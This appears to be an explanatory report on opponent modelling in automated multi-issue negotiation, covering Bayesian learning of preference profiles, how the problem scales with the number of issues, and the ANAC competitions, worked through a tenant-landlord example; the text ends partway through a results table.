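# Uncertainty about the other side's preferences in automated negotiation with many issues

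## How automated negotiation works and what an agent does not know

In automated negotiation, a computer program called an agent makes and answers offers for at least one of the parties. Work on negotiating agents began in the 1980s and grew with online commerce, in the hope that software would save people time and find deals they overlook. Computers are good at searching through possible deals. Working out what the other party would like is much harder, because an agent normally has a full description of its own side's preferences and none of the other side's. It has to infer the other side's preferences, mostly from the offers it receives.

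That inference produces an opponent model, which is an estimate of the other party's preferences, limits, deadline or way of bargaining. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys these models from the first ones, around 1997, up to 2014. The field uses the word "opponent" by convention, but the other party may be friendly, and a good model can help both sides.

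### A flat to let

Suppose a tenant and a landlord have two matters, or issues, to settle: the monthly rent and the length of the lease. Each possible settlement of an issue is an option. The rent can be $1,800, $1,900 or $2,000, and the lease can run for one, two or three years. An offer, or bid, names one option for every issue, such as "$1,900 for two years". Three rents and three lease lengths make nine possible deals, which together are called the outcome space. A third issue with two options, parking or no parking, would double the number of deals to eighteen.

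In most research, the parties bargain under the alternating-offers protocol. One party opens with an offer. The other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away, and the turns continue until somebody accepts, somebody leaves or time runs out. According to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020), these moves are the only communication in the kind of negotiation that dominates the field. The tenant cannot explain that a new job might mean moving next year, and can only make offers with short leases.

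Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) gives the classic analysis of the protocol. Two players divide a pie of size 1, and each round of delay reduces a share to a fraction d₁ of its value for the first player and d₂ for the second. The only split consistent with rational play gives the first player (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If both fractions are 0.9, that is 0.1/0.19, or about 53% of the pie. Both players know both fractions, so they can work out the split before anyone makes an offer. A negotiating agent usually lacks this knowledge, so it cannot use the formula.

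The parties must agree by a deadline, which is either a time or a number of rounds. The deadline puts pressure on them and also limits what an agent can learn, since with unlimited time it could try one proposal after another until it had mapped the other side's preferences. Each party also has a reservation value, which is the value of its best alternative if the talks fail, and a rational party rejects any deal worth less to it than that. A tenant with a decent second flat lined up, for example, has a high reservation value.

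### What a deal is worth to each side

A party's preference profile says how much it values every possible deal. Researchers usually write the profile as a utility function, which assigns each deal a number, and the most common kind by far is additive. An additive utility function scores each issue separately and adds up the scores:

U(deal) = w₁ · e₁(option on issue 1) + … + wₙ · eₙ(option on issue n)

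Each w is an issue weight, the relative importance of that issue to the party, and the weights sum to 1. Each e is an evaluation function, which gives every option of one issue a score, here between 0 and 1. The formula is easy to compute, but it values each issue independently of the others, so it cannot describe a tenant who would gladly accept a three-year lease at a low rent but refuse one at a high rent.

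Suppose the tenant wants a low rent and a short lease, and the landlord wants the reverse. Each scores their favourite option on an issue 1, the middle option 0.5 and the worst 0. The tenant gives rent a weight of 0.7 and the lease 0.3, while the landlord, who wants to avoid an empty flat, gives rent 0.3 and the lease 0.7. A two-year lease at $1,900 gives the tenant a utility of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. Utilities for the other eight deals are calculated the same way.

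| Rent | Lease | Worth to tenant | Worth to landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 1 year | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $1,800 | 2 years | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| $1,800 | 3 years | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| $1,900 | 1 year | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| $1,900 | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $1,900 | 3 years | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| $2,000 | 1 year | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $2,000 | 2 years | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| $2,000 | 3 years | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Splitting the difference on both issues looks fair and leaves each party with 0.50. But from there the tenant can give up a year of flexibility, which costs the tenant 0.15 and brings the landlord 0.35, while the landlord takes $100 off the rent, which costs the landlord 0.15 and brings the tenant 0.35. Both end at 0.70. The whole gain comes from the difference in weights. Had both parties put 0.7 on rent, the two utilities would add up to exactly 1 in every row, and whatever one gained the other would lose. (The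 numbers are not a common currency, though. Each party's scale runs from its own worst deal to its own best, so 0.70 and 0.70 does not mean that the two are equally happy.)

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other, and the set of such deals is the Pareto frontier. Five of the nine deals are on the frontier: the three at $1,800 and the other two with a three-year lease. The even compromise is not on it, because both parties prefer $1,800 for three years.

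If the tenant's reservation value is 0.40 and the landlord's is 0.30, three deals meet both: $1,800 for two years, $1,800 for three years, and $1,900 for two years. These deals form the zone of possible agreement. One of them is wasteful, and it is the one two polite people would tend towards.

Experiments use somewhat larger versions of the same setup. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) had people plan a shared holiday with a robot. There were four issues with four options each, which made 256 possible deals. The weights were 0.48 for the destination, 0.32 for the accommodation, 0.16 for the events and 0.04 for the season. The best balanced deal, the one with the highest product of the two utilities, was worth 0.80 to each side. The agreements people reached with the robot averaged between 0.73 and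 0.76 for each side.

### Why the parties keep quiet

Each agent knows only its own side's column of the table, so neither can tell where the Pareto frontier lies. Exchanging columns would show them, but a party that reveals its preferences risks being exploited. If the tenant learned that the landlord would settle for anything above 0.30, the tenant could refuse everything except $1,800 for two years, and the landlord would get 0.35 when 0.70 was possible.

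An agent can also gain by misleading the other side about its preferences. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an international tournament that has run since 2010, made deception the theme of one of its leagues in 2026. The rules, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), open with an example in which Anna and Bart are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, they might agree that Anna gets the cherries, Bart gets the bananas and they split the apples. If Anna pretends to love bananas, she can appear to make a concession by giving them up in return for all the apples and cherries, and Bart will think he has done well.

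In the contest, which ended in August 2026, an agent's score was the fraction of the distance from its reservation value to its best possible deal that it had captured. The tenant at 0.70 would score (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5. The two agents also divided one extra point in proportion to how accurately each had ranked the possible deals by the other's utility. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the point would split 0.6 to 0.4. An agent could therefore gain by inferring its opponent's preferences well or by hiding its own, so the offers a model has to learn from in such a setting are made partly to mislead it.

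Secrecy has its own cost, since two parties who hide their weights may never find the trade that would help them both. An opponent model is a way to recover some of that loss without anyone having to confess. Baarslag and colleagues found that everything such models try to learn comes down to four attributes of the other party:

- its preference profile, for instance that the tenant cares more about rent than about the lease;
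- its acceptance strategy, which in the simplest case is just the reservation value, the point below which it will refuse;
- its deadline, since a party often concedes sharply when time is nearly up;
- its bidding strategy, meaning what it will offer next and how fast it will give way.

The rest of this report is mainly about preferences, because an agent needs to know what the other side wants to find trades across issues. Even a rough model helps if it ranks deals in the other side's order of preference. In practice, the four unknowns are hard to tell apart. For example, a tenant who suddenly offers $1,800 for three years may care little about the length of the lease, or may have to leave the old flat by Friday.

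### Inside a negotiating agent

In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues proposed dividing an agent into three parts: a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy. They developed this division, which is now common, using 21 agents from the ANAC tournaments of 2010 to 2012.

When an offer arrives, the agent first updates its record of the talks and its opponent model. The bidding strategy then settles how much utility to ask for. Many agents do this by the clock, with a target that slides from a ceiling down to a floor:

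target = floor + (ceiling − floor) · (1 − t^(1/e))

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, and e sets how fast the agent concedes. If the tenant's agent starts at 1 and ends at its reservation value of 0.40, then halfway through it still asks for 0.98 with e = 0.2, but only 0.58 with e = 2. Researchers call the first kind of strategy Boulware and the second Conceder.

Next the agent looks for deals near its target and uses the opponent model to choose among them. Suppose the tenant's target has fallen to about 0.65. Two deals are close to it, $1,900 for one year (worth 0.65 to the tenant) and $1,800 for three years (worth 0.70). The difference is small for the tenant, but the first deal is worth 0.15 to the landlord and the second 0.70, so the landlord will almost certainly reject the first and there is a good chance they will accept the second. An agent with no opponent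 model can't tell which deal the landlord is more likely to accept.

The agent applies its acceptance strategy last because it must first choose a counteroffer to compare with the other side's offer. Usually, the agent accepts if that offer is worth more to it than the counteroffer it is about to send.

It is hard to tell from a tournament score why an agent won, so researchers study these parts separately. An agent may predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes too quickly. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a recent competition agent that still has the same three parts, with the modelling part divided into one model of what the opponent prefers and another of how it bids.

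### Who sits on the other side

How much an agent can learn depends heavily on whether it faces another agent or a person. Baarslag and colleagues estimate that two agents may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, while two people may exchange as few as ten. Competitions supply most of the evidence on agents facing agents. For example, the results page of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists a single ranking tournament of 25,600 negotiations. Trials closer to daily life have begun. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads market among its San Francisco employees for a week to test how well AI agents could represent both buyer and seller.

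An agent has very little data to learn from when it negotiates with a person. In a study by Keskin and colleagues, 66 students bargained with a robot and reached agreement after an average of 8.56 rounds under one version of its software and 7.61 under another. People also give other signals, and the robot adjusted its demands to the students' facial expressions. ANAC also runs a league for agents that negotiate with humans, and the rules in its *Call for Submissions* (2026) let the agents attach written messages to their offers.

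In a third arrangement, the software advises a person who negotiates, and may show that person an estimate of what the other party wants. These negotiation support systems also have few offers to learn from, and they need their users' trust. Vente and colleagues list trust among the main obstacles to wider use, along with the effort of getting users to state their own preferences. They also note that the software should be predictable only to its user, because a predictable negotiator is easy to exploit. One remedy they favour is to tell the user how uncertain the software's estimates are.

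### Putting numbers on doubt

To do that, a model needs more than a single best guess. It can use a probability distribution, which lists hypotheses and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For example, the landlord might consider two hypotheses, that the tenant cares mostly about rent or mostly about being free to leave after a year. With no other information, the landlord gives each a probability of 0.5.

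Then the tenant offers $1,800 for three years. The landlord reckons that a rent-minded tenant would make such an offer 60% of the time at this stage, and a freedom-minded tenant 20% of the time. Bayes' rule says how far the offer should shift the landlord's opinion. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the chance of the evidence if it were true, divided by the same product summed over all the hypotheses:

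(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The updated probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, are the posterior. After a second offer of the same kind, the agent would start from these probabilities and, using the same two percentages, raise the 0.75 to 0.90.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and so how much doubt remains. To compute it, multiply each probability by its logarithm to base 2, add up the results and reverse the sign. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, the amount that one yes-or-no answer could settle, and four equally likely ones have 2. After the tenant's first offer the landlord is left with

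−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

so the offer removed about a fifth of a bit. That is not much for a rather telling offer.

The landlord's 0.75 depends on the 60% and the 20%, which are assumptions about how tenants bargain. If tenants of both kinds open with long leases just to seem agreeable, the offer gives no evidence about the weights, and the 0.75 is unjustified. A real negotiation also requires far more than two hypotheses. Baarslag and colleagues warn that even with additive utility, the number of preference profiles to consider grows exponentially with the number of issues.

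## Why preferences are harder to learn as issues multiply

Each issue added to a negotiation multiplies the number of possible deals and the number of preference profiles the other side might have. It also raises the amount of evidence an agent needs to tell those profiles apart. A faster computer lets the agent search more deals and track more profiles, but it doesn't increase the number of offers the other side sends, which the agent needs as evidence.

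### Counting deals and profiles

Suppose the tenant and the landlord have seven options on every issue and keep adding issues, such as the deposit, the furniture and the notice period. With n issues, there are 7^n possible deals.

The number of possible preference profiles depends on which differences between them are counted. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, kept the additive utility function and simplified both of its parts. For the weights, they considered only the issues' order of importance. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank n issues, and each ranking fixes the weights. With four issues, the weights are always 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the only unknown is which issue gets which weight.

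The evaluation functions were limited to three kinds of shape. Scores can fall steadily from the lowest option to the highest, rise steadily, or rise to a peak in between and then fall. An issue with seven options therefore has seven possible shapes, one for each option that could be the favourite.

With n issues and m shapes, there are n! · m^n profiles. Three issues and seven shapes give 3! × 7^3 = 6 × 343 = 2,058 profiles.

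| Issues | Possible deals | Orderings of the issues | Preference profiles | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 343 | 6 | 2,058 | 11 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 120 | 2,016,840 | 21 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 5,040 | about 4.15 billion | 32 |
| 10 | about 282 million | 3,628,800 | about 10^15 | 50 |

The last column is the entropy when every profile is equally likely.

These counts are low because they rest on strict assumptions. Seven paint colours have no natural order, so a tenant could rank them in any of 5,040 ways. If every issue were like that, seven issues would allow about 4 × 10^29 profiles, or 98 bits. Real weights also vary continuously. The table therefore describes one hypothesis space (the set of profiles a particular method can consider). A designer can make that space larger or smaller.

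In the last two columns, going from three issues to ten multiplies the number of profiles by about 500 billion but raises the bits only from 11 to 50. The computing problem therefore grows far faster than the amount of evidence needed, which grows only somewhat faster than the number of issues.

### What the computer can handle

With additive utility, the number of deals is the milder problem. Seven issues with seven options each allow 823,543 deals, but a computer can quickly work out the value of every one by adding up the right scores from a list of 49. When issues interact, this method fails, and an agent may have to sample deals instead of evaluating them all. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) describes a test with such preferences, in which the number of issues rose from four to seven but the number of sampled deals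 stayed the same. One method's performance dropped drastically as issues were added. This result concerns an agent's search through its own preferences, before it tries to learn the other side's.

Profiles are a bigger problem because an exact learner has to revise the probability of every profile after every offer. At a billion revisions a second, that would take about four seconds per offer with seven issues and twelve days with ten. Storing the probabilities at eight bytes each would take 33 gigabytes with seven issues and 8 million gigabytes with ten. Hindriks and Tykhonov concluded that exact updating was not feasible in larger negotiations and proposed an approximation that learns about each issue separately.

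Time spent computing also leaves less time for bargaining. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues tested several opponent models in the same agents under a three-minute deadline. With most of the models, the agents completed about 7,000 rounds or more, but with one of the slower models they completed only about 4,700. When the clock stopped during each round, so that computing used up none of the deadline, the slow model gave the best results of all the models that had to learn. With the clock running, it was barely better than no model. Baarslag and colleagues left out two other models because their designers had not built them for more than 1,000 possible deals, a limit that four issues with seven options each already exceed.

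### How much an offer reveals

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can learn only from the offers it receives. Hindriks and Tykhonov say a negotiation typically takes about 5 to 30 moves. To find one profile among 4.15 billion, an agent would have to learn about 6 bits from each of 5 offers, or about 1 bit from each of 30. By comparison, the tenant's offer of $1,800 for three years provided about a fifth of a bit. Two software agents negotiating over 7,000 rounds have a much better chance, because they need to learn less than a hundredth of a bit per round.

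An offer can carry a lot of information because it specifies an option on every issue. If the tenant opens with the best possible deal for the tenant, that offer shows the tenant's favourite option on all seven issues. Under the scheme of seven shapes, it also identifies every evaluation function, which removes almost 20 of the 32 bits of uncertainty. Adding issues makes the problem larger, but it also makes the opening offer more informative.

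The remaining 12 bits specify the tenant's ranking of the issues by importance. The opening offer gives no evidence about this ranking, because a tenant's ideal deal combines the favourite option on every issue whatever the weights are. The only evidence about the weights is what the tenant gives up afterwards, and it is weak for several reasons.

One difficulty is that the landlord sees the tenant's concession but not how much utility the tenant gave up. Suppose the tenant moves from $1,800 for one year to $1,800 for three years. Under additive utility, the tenant loses exactly the weight on lease length. A landlord who thinks the tenant is giving up 0.05 of utility will put that weight at 0.05, and one who thinks the tenant is conceding quickly might put it at 0.3. The offer is consistent with both estimates, so the landlord has to assume something about how fast the tenant concedes to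 choose between them.

Early offers also cluster around the sender's favourite deal. Suppose a tenant is negotiating over seven equally important issues with seven options each, and the tenant's scores for the options on each issue fall in equal steps from 1 to 0. Only 330 of the 823,543 possible deals are worth 0.9 or more to the tenant, and none of them includes either of the two least-liked options on any issue. If the tenant uses a Boulware agent that lowers its target from 1 to 0.40 with e = 0.2, the target stays above 0.9 for the first 70% of the time. During that period, the landlord gets no direct evidence of how much the tenant dislikes those options and can only estimate it by assuming a shape for the tenant's scores.

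More offers of the same kind do not always help. In the original flat example with nine deals, any tenant who puts a weight above two-thirds on rent ranks the deals in the same order, whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.95. If the tenant offers the deals in that order, the landlord could see all nine and still not know which weight the tenant has. Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledge the general problem that several profiles may predict almost the same utilities for a series of offers, and that only further evidence can separate them.

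The tenant may also be bluffing. An agent that treats a deceptive offer as sincere becomes more confident in the wrong preference profile.

Researchers have recently become interested in what negotiators say, partly because offers are weak evidence of their preferences. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, argue that methods using only numbers give unstable and incomplete estimates when several parties negotiate over several issues. They add the parties' messages to the model.

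### What happens in experiments

Few experiments vary only the number of issues. Most compare a few ready-made scenarios that also differ in the number of options, the spread of the deals and how much the two sides' interests conflict.

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their learning agents in a job negotiation over five issues, where only those agents reached an agreement close to the Pareto frontier. In a second scenario, with ten issues and 7,128,000 possible deals, all the agents had more trouble staying near the frontier. The learning agents still got the best agreement, but their offers along the way were only about as good as those of a rival that treated all issues as equally important. The learning agent without prior knowledge of the subject also made some large missteps, proposing deals that were worse for both sides than deals it had already offered. But the learning agents used the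 approximate method in this scenario, so the extra issues may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

Later tests of the same two methods help to separate these causes. The tests used simulated negotiations over four, six, eight or ten issues, with ten options per issue, and measured how far the agent's offers fell short of the Pareto frontier in the other side's utility. With exact learning, the average shortfall was 0.03 for four issues and 0.04 for six, but the computation took too long beyond seven issues. With the approximation, it was 0.06 for four issues, 0.08 for six, 0.11 for eight and 0.13 for ten. Agents that had no model and conceded according to the time elapsed fell short by about 0.34 for every number of issues.

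The approximation and the extra issues both made the results somewhat worse, but by much less than the profile count would suggest. With one shape for each of the ten options, going from four issues to ten multiplies the number of profiles by about 150 billion, while the shortfall roughly doubled. The conditions were fairly easy, since the utilities were additive and none of the simulated opponents tried to deceive.

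A larger outcome space can even make an opponent model more worthwhile. Baarslag and colleagues compared agents with and without opponent models in 17,920 negotiations across seven scenarios, which ranged from 27 to 188,160 possible deals.

| Size of the outcome space | Gain from perfect knowledge | Gain from the four best models |
|---|---|---|
| Small (27 to 384 deals) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Medium (1,600 to 15,625) | 0.022 | 0.018 |
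| Large (188,160) | 0.041 | 0.039 |

The gains are in utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small outcome space, an agent often finds a good deal without knowing what the other side wants. In a larger one, a smaller share of the deals is Pareto optimal, so knowing where those deals are helps more. The four best models achieved nearly all of the gain possible with perfect knowledge, even in the largest scenario. But only one scenario counted as large, and the gain correlated more strongly with how widely a scenario's deals were scattered away from the Pareto frontier (0.78) than with the number of deals (0.63). The agents also exchanged thousands of offers, so the results are weak evidence about negotiations that end after ten.

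A larger outcome space can also make it easier to recognise an opponent's bidding strategy. The system described in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) was generally more accurate at this in larger outcome spaces, with the level of conflict held almost constant. However, its task was easier because it assumed that the opponent's preferences came from a known set. It was even more accurate when it knew the preferences exactly, so recognising a strategy does not remove the need to learn them.

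Few recent studies vary the number of issues. One that does, *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), compares negotiations over one, three, five and seven issues with seven options each, but its negotiators were people bargaining with an AI. It also gave every issue the same weight, so there was no order of importance to learn.

### How good a model has to be

An agent can find a good trade without knowing the exact profile, as long as it knows one issue that matters more to it than to the other side and another that matters less. Finding out which of seven issues the other side cares about most takes less than 3 bits, against 12 for the complete ranking. Hindriks and Tykhonov were content to learn rankings because earlier work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, which they cite, held that a ranking of the weights is typically enough to make trades and greatly improve the outcome. For example,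 the weights in the holiday that people planned with a robot were 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04. A model with the right ranking would use 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and be off by at most 0.08 on any issue.

The model can also be wrong about most of the outcome space without doing harm, because the agent uses it only to compare deals near its own target. If the landlord will never agree to the lowest two rents, the model's scores for them don't matter.

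A ranking is less useful for deciding how hard to push. The tenants with weights of 0.7 and 0.95 on rent rank all nine deals identically, so the same trades appeal to both. But $1,900 for three years is worth 0.35 to the first and about 0.48 to the second. If both have a reservation value of 0.40, the first would refuse that deal and the second would sign. A landlord who knew only the complete ranking could not predict whether a given tenant would sign.

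Some agents negotiate without modeling the other side. The best-known example is MiCRO, a strategy introduced in de Jonge's *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). A MiCRO agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself. Each time the other side makes a new offer, the agent proposes the next deal on its list. If the other side repeats an earlier offer, the agent does the same. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

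This works in the small negotiation over the flat. The tenant asks for $1,800 for one year and the landlord for $2,000 for three. The tenant moves to $1,800 for two years and the landlord to $1,900 for three. The tenant then offers $1,800 for three years, which is also the next deal on the landlord's list, so the landlord accepts. They reach the deal worth 0.70 to each without learning anything about each other's weights.

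MiCRO, which does not model its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four past ANAC tournaments. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) report that it also came second of 15 in the 2023 competition, and that a three-party version outperformed earlier winners. De Jonge concludes that the standard test scenarios are too simple, and still regards opponent modelling as essential. His criticism also bears on the results of Baarslag and colleagues, who took most of their scenarios from ANAC.

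MiCRO is unaffected by the number of possible profiles, but it concedes slowly when there are many possible deals. If it negotiated for the tenant with seven equally important issues, and the opponent made a new offer every time, it would still be asking for 0.95 after 30 offers and 0.79 after 7,200. Two programs can exchange that many offers in a few minutes, but a human landlord would stop answering long before then.

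## Bayesian learning over possible preference profiles

When an agent will receive only ten or twenty offers, it has to learn as much as it can from each one. An agent using Bayesian learning lists the profiles the other side might have and revises the probability of each after every offer, as the landlord did with two guesses about the tenant. A designer has to decide which profiles to list and how a party with a given profile would bargain, and the assumptions about bargaining cause the most trouble.

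### Learning a price limit, or choosing from a list

*Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) describes an early version in which a buyer estimates a single number, the supplier's reservation price, which is the lowest price the supplier would take. In the paper's example, the buyer thinks this limit is either $100 or $90, with equal probability, and believes that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their limit. The supplier asks for $117. The buyer puts the chance of that request at 30% if the limit is $100 and 5% if it is $90, so the probability of $100 rises from 50% to 85.7%. The buyer's average estimate rises from $95.00 to $98.57.

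The conclusion depends heavily on the 17% markup. If suppliers in this trade usually add 30%, a supplier with a limit of $90 would ask for $117, so that request would be evidence for the lower limit. Zeng and Sycara say the buyer could learn the markup as well, but they kept it fixed in their simulations.

Those simulations included 500 random price negotiations for each pairing of agents. The score was the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split earned 0.25. Two learning agents averaged 0.22 and needed 24 proposals, while two agents that didn't learn averaged 0.18 and needed 34. When only the buyer learned, the score fell to 0.15 because the buyer gained at the supplier's expense.

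A preference profile has many more parts than a price limit. Lin, Kraus and colleagues kept the problem small in *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* (2008) by giving their agent a short list of complete profiles, called types, and assuming that the other party had one of them. According to Bonardi's presentation of the paper, the agent uses an offer's Luce number to judge how likely each type is to make that offer. The Luce number is the offer's utility to that type divided by the sum of that type's utilities for all possible offers.

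In the flat example, one type of tenant might give rent a weight of 0.7 and the lease a weight of 0.3, and another type might do the reverse. An offer of $1,800 for three years is worth 0.70 to the rent-minded type and 0.30 to the other. The values of the nine deals add up to 4.5 for each type, so under Luce's rule the rent-minded type makes this offer with probability 0.70/4.5 = 0.156 and the other type with probability 0.30/4.5 = 0.067. If the types were equally likely before the offer, the rent-minded type now has a probability of 0.70.

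An agent can quickly update its probabilities over a list of opponent types, but it can never learn a profile that is missing from the list, and someone has to write the list. Newer methods can learn the list from data. *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models* (2025), which deals with multi-agent settings in general, trains a neural network to sort observed behaviour into a small catalogue of types. The agent then keeps a probability for each type as it plays.

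### Hindriks and Tykhonov's model

Hindriks and Tykhonov replaced the hand-written list with every combination of an order of importance and a shape for each issue. They rank the n issues from r = 1 for the least important to r = n for the most important, and each issue gets the weight

w = 2r / (n(n + 1))

With two issues, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, in either order. Scores across an issue's options fall, rise or peak in between, so an issue with three options has three possible shapes. Two such issues give the agent 2! × 3² = 18 profiles to consider.

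The agent also needs to know how likely each profile makes a given offer. It never sees what an offer is worth to the other side. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore assume that the other side opens with its best deal and then lowers its demands at a steady rate, so that its offer in round t is worth about

target = 1 − 0.05t

to itself. This target reaches zero after 20 rounds, which suits a short negotiation. The agent works out what the offer would be worth if profile h were the true one, written u(offer | h), and compares that with the target using a normal curve:

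P(offer | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u(offer | h) − target)² / (2σ²))

A profile scores highest if it makes the offer worth exactly the target. The spread, σ, controls how fast the score drops as the gap grows. At a gap of one σ, the score is 61% of the maximum. At two it is 14%, and at three it is 1%. (Strictly, the formula scores the offer's utility and not the offer itself. It ignores how many other deals the party could have proposed at the same level.)

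The agent then uses these scores in Bayes' rule to update the probability of every profile. To judge a possible counteroffer, the agent takes the average of its utility over all profiles, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility = Σ P(h) · u(offer | h)

Averaging can also help when a party's real scores match none of the listed shapes, because a mixture of two shapes can come closer than either alone. Hindriks and Tykhonov compare the probabilities to degrees of membership in a fuzzy set, where something can belong partly to several categories. But this makes the probabilities harder to read as a measure of doubt, because an even split between two shapes could mean either that the agent can't tell which is right or that the truth lies between them.

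### Two offers from the tenant

Suppose the landlord's agent uses this method with σ = 0.1 and starts with all 18 profiles equally likely. The tenant opens with $1,800 for one year, when the target is 1. This offer is worth 1 if the tenant likes low rents and short leases best, and at most 0.67 under any other pair of shapes. The offer therefore raises the probability of the correct pair of shapes from 0.11 to 0.99. Like any opening offer, it gives no information about the weights.

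From here on, the example ignores the small remaining doubt about the shapes, and the agent updates only when the tenant's offer changes. At t = 4, the tenant proposes $1,800 for two years. The rent still scores 1, and the lease now scores 0.5:

- if rent matters more, the offer is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83 to the tenant;
- if the lease matters more, it is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67.

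The target is 0.80, so the gaps are 0.03 and 0.13. Leaving out the factor that both scores share, the normal curve gives 0.946 and 0.411, and the probability that rent matters more becomes

0.946 / (0.946 + 0.411) ≈ 0.70

The agent expects the tenant to have given up about 0.20 by now. Adding a year to the lease would have meant giving up 0.17 if rent matters more to the tenant and 0.33 if the lease does, and 0.17 is closer to the expected 0.20.

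### Preferences or concession?

Suppose the tenant concedes faster than the agent assumes, and the right target at t = 4 is 0.65. The gaps become 0.18 and 0.02, and the same two offers now support the opposite conclusion, since the probability that rent matters more is 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.986), or about 0.16.

The landlord still can't see how much the tenant loses from the longer lease. The tenant's preferences and rate of concession are confounded, meaning that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The agent assumes a concession rate of 0.05 per round, and a small error in that rate is enough to reverse its conclusion about the tenant's preferences, which flips at 0.0625.

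The mistake also affects the agent's offers. With the slower rate, the agent estimates that $1,800 for two years is worth 0.78 to the tenant and $1,900 for one year is worth 0.72. With the faster rate, the estimates are 0.69 and 0.81, so the agent would propose the opposite trade.

A designer can guard against this to some extent by choosing a larger σ. Hindriks and Tykhonov describe σ as the agent's certainty about the other side's tactics. A small value makes learning faster, and they warn that too small a value may lead to incorrect results. In the example, the probability that rent matters more changes as follows:

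| σ | Target 0.80 | Target 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

With σ = 0.2, the agent stays nearly undecided, but it also learns little. A larger σ only delays the problem, because the formula treats the gap in each round as independent random noise, while a wrong concession rate shifts every estimate in the same direction, by more each round.

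Suppose the tenant next offers $1,800 for three years at t = 8. With σ = 0.1, an agent that assumes a rate of 0.05 assigns a probability of 0.98 to rent mattering more. An agent that assumes 0.0875, the rate that produced the target of 0.65, assigns more than 0.999 to the lease mattering more. With σ = 0.2, their probabilities that rent matters more are 0.74 and 0.11, so they still disagree.

Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that the spread of the probabilities could show whether the agent is learning. If a few profiles stand out, learning has probably worked. If the probabilities stay nearly equal, the other side may be bidding erratically, and the agent might do better to hold firm and wait for a good offer. This check can detect an agent that has learned nothing, but it would not flag either of the two agents here, because both have sharply concentrated probabilities even though at least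 one is badly wrong.

A more cautious agent would treat the concession rate as another unknown. Suppose it considers both rates and both orders of importance, and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each combination:

| What matters more | Concession per round | After the two-year offer | After the three-year offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Rent | 0.0875 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
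| Lease | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Lease | 0.0875 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The last offer almost eliminates two of the combinations, but it leaves the landlord nearly as unsure as before about whether rent or the lease matters more to the tenant. Another offer, such as $1,900 for one year, could settle that. To a tenant who cares more about rent, this offer would be worth 0.67, the same as the previous one. To a tenant who cares more about the lease, the value would jump from 0.33 to 0.83, which is unlikely at either rate of concession. Two offers made close together can reveal the weights because the tenant's target value barely changes between them.

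### Assuming only that the other side concedes

In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita (2023) compare each new offer with the previous one instead of using a target. They assume only that the other side tends to concede over time. A profile gets the full score if it makes the new offer worth no more to the other side than the previous one, however large the drop. If it makes the new offer worth more, its score falls as the increase grows.

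In the flat example, this method would leave the two orders of importance equally likely after the two-year and three-year offers. If the tenant then proposed $1,900 for one year, the method would strongly favour the order that ranks rent higher. The agent learns more slowly but avoids the false certainty that a fixed rate can produce.

Chang and Fujita tested the idea on sequences of 5,000 offers from 27 simulated agents, one for each combination of nine strategies and three levels of random noise. They compared it with Hindriks and Tykhonov's model, using the same hypotheses for both, and measured the correlation between the estimated and true utilities of the possible deals. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

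| How the other side bargains | Fixed target | Only a tendency to concede |
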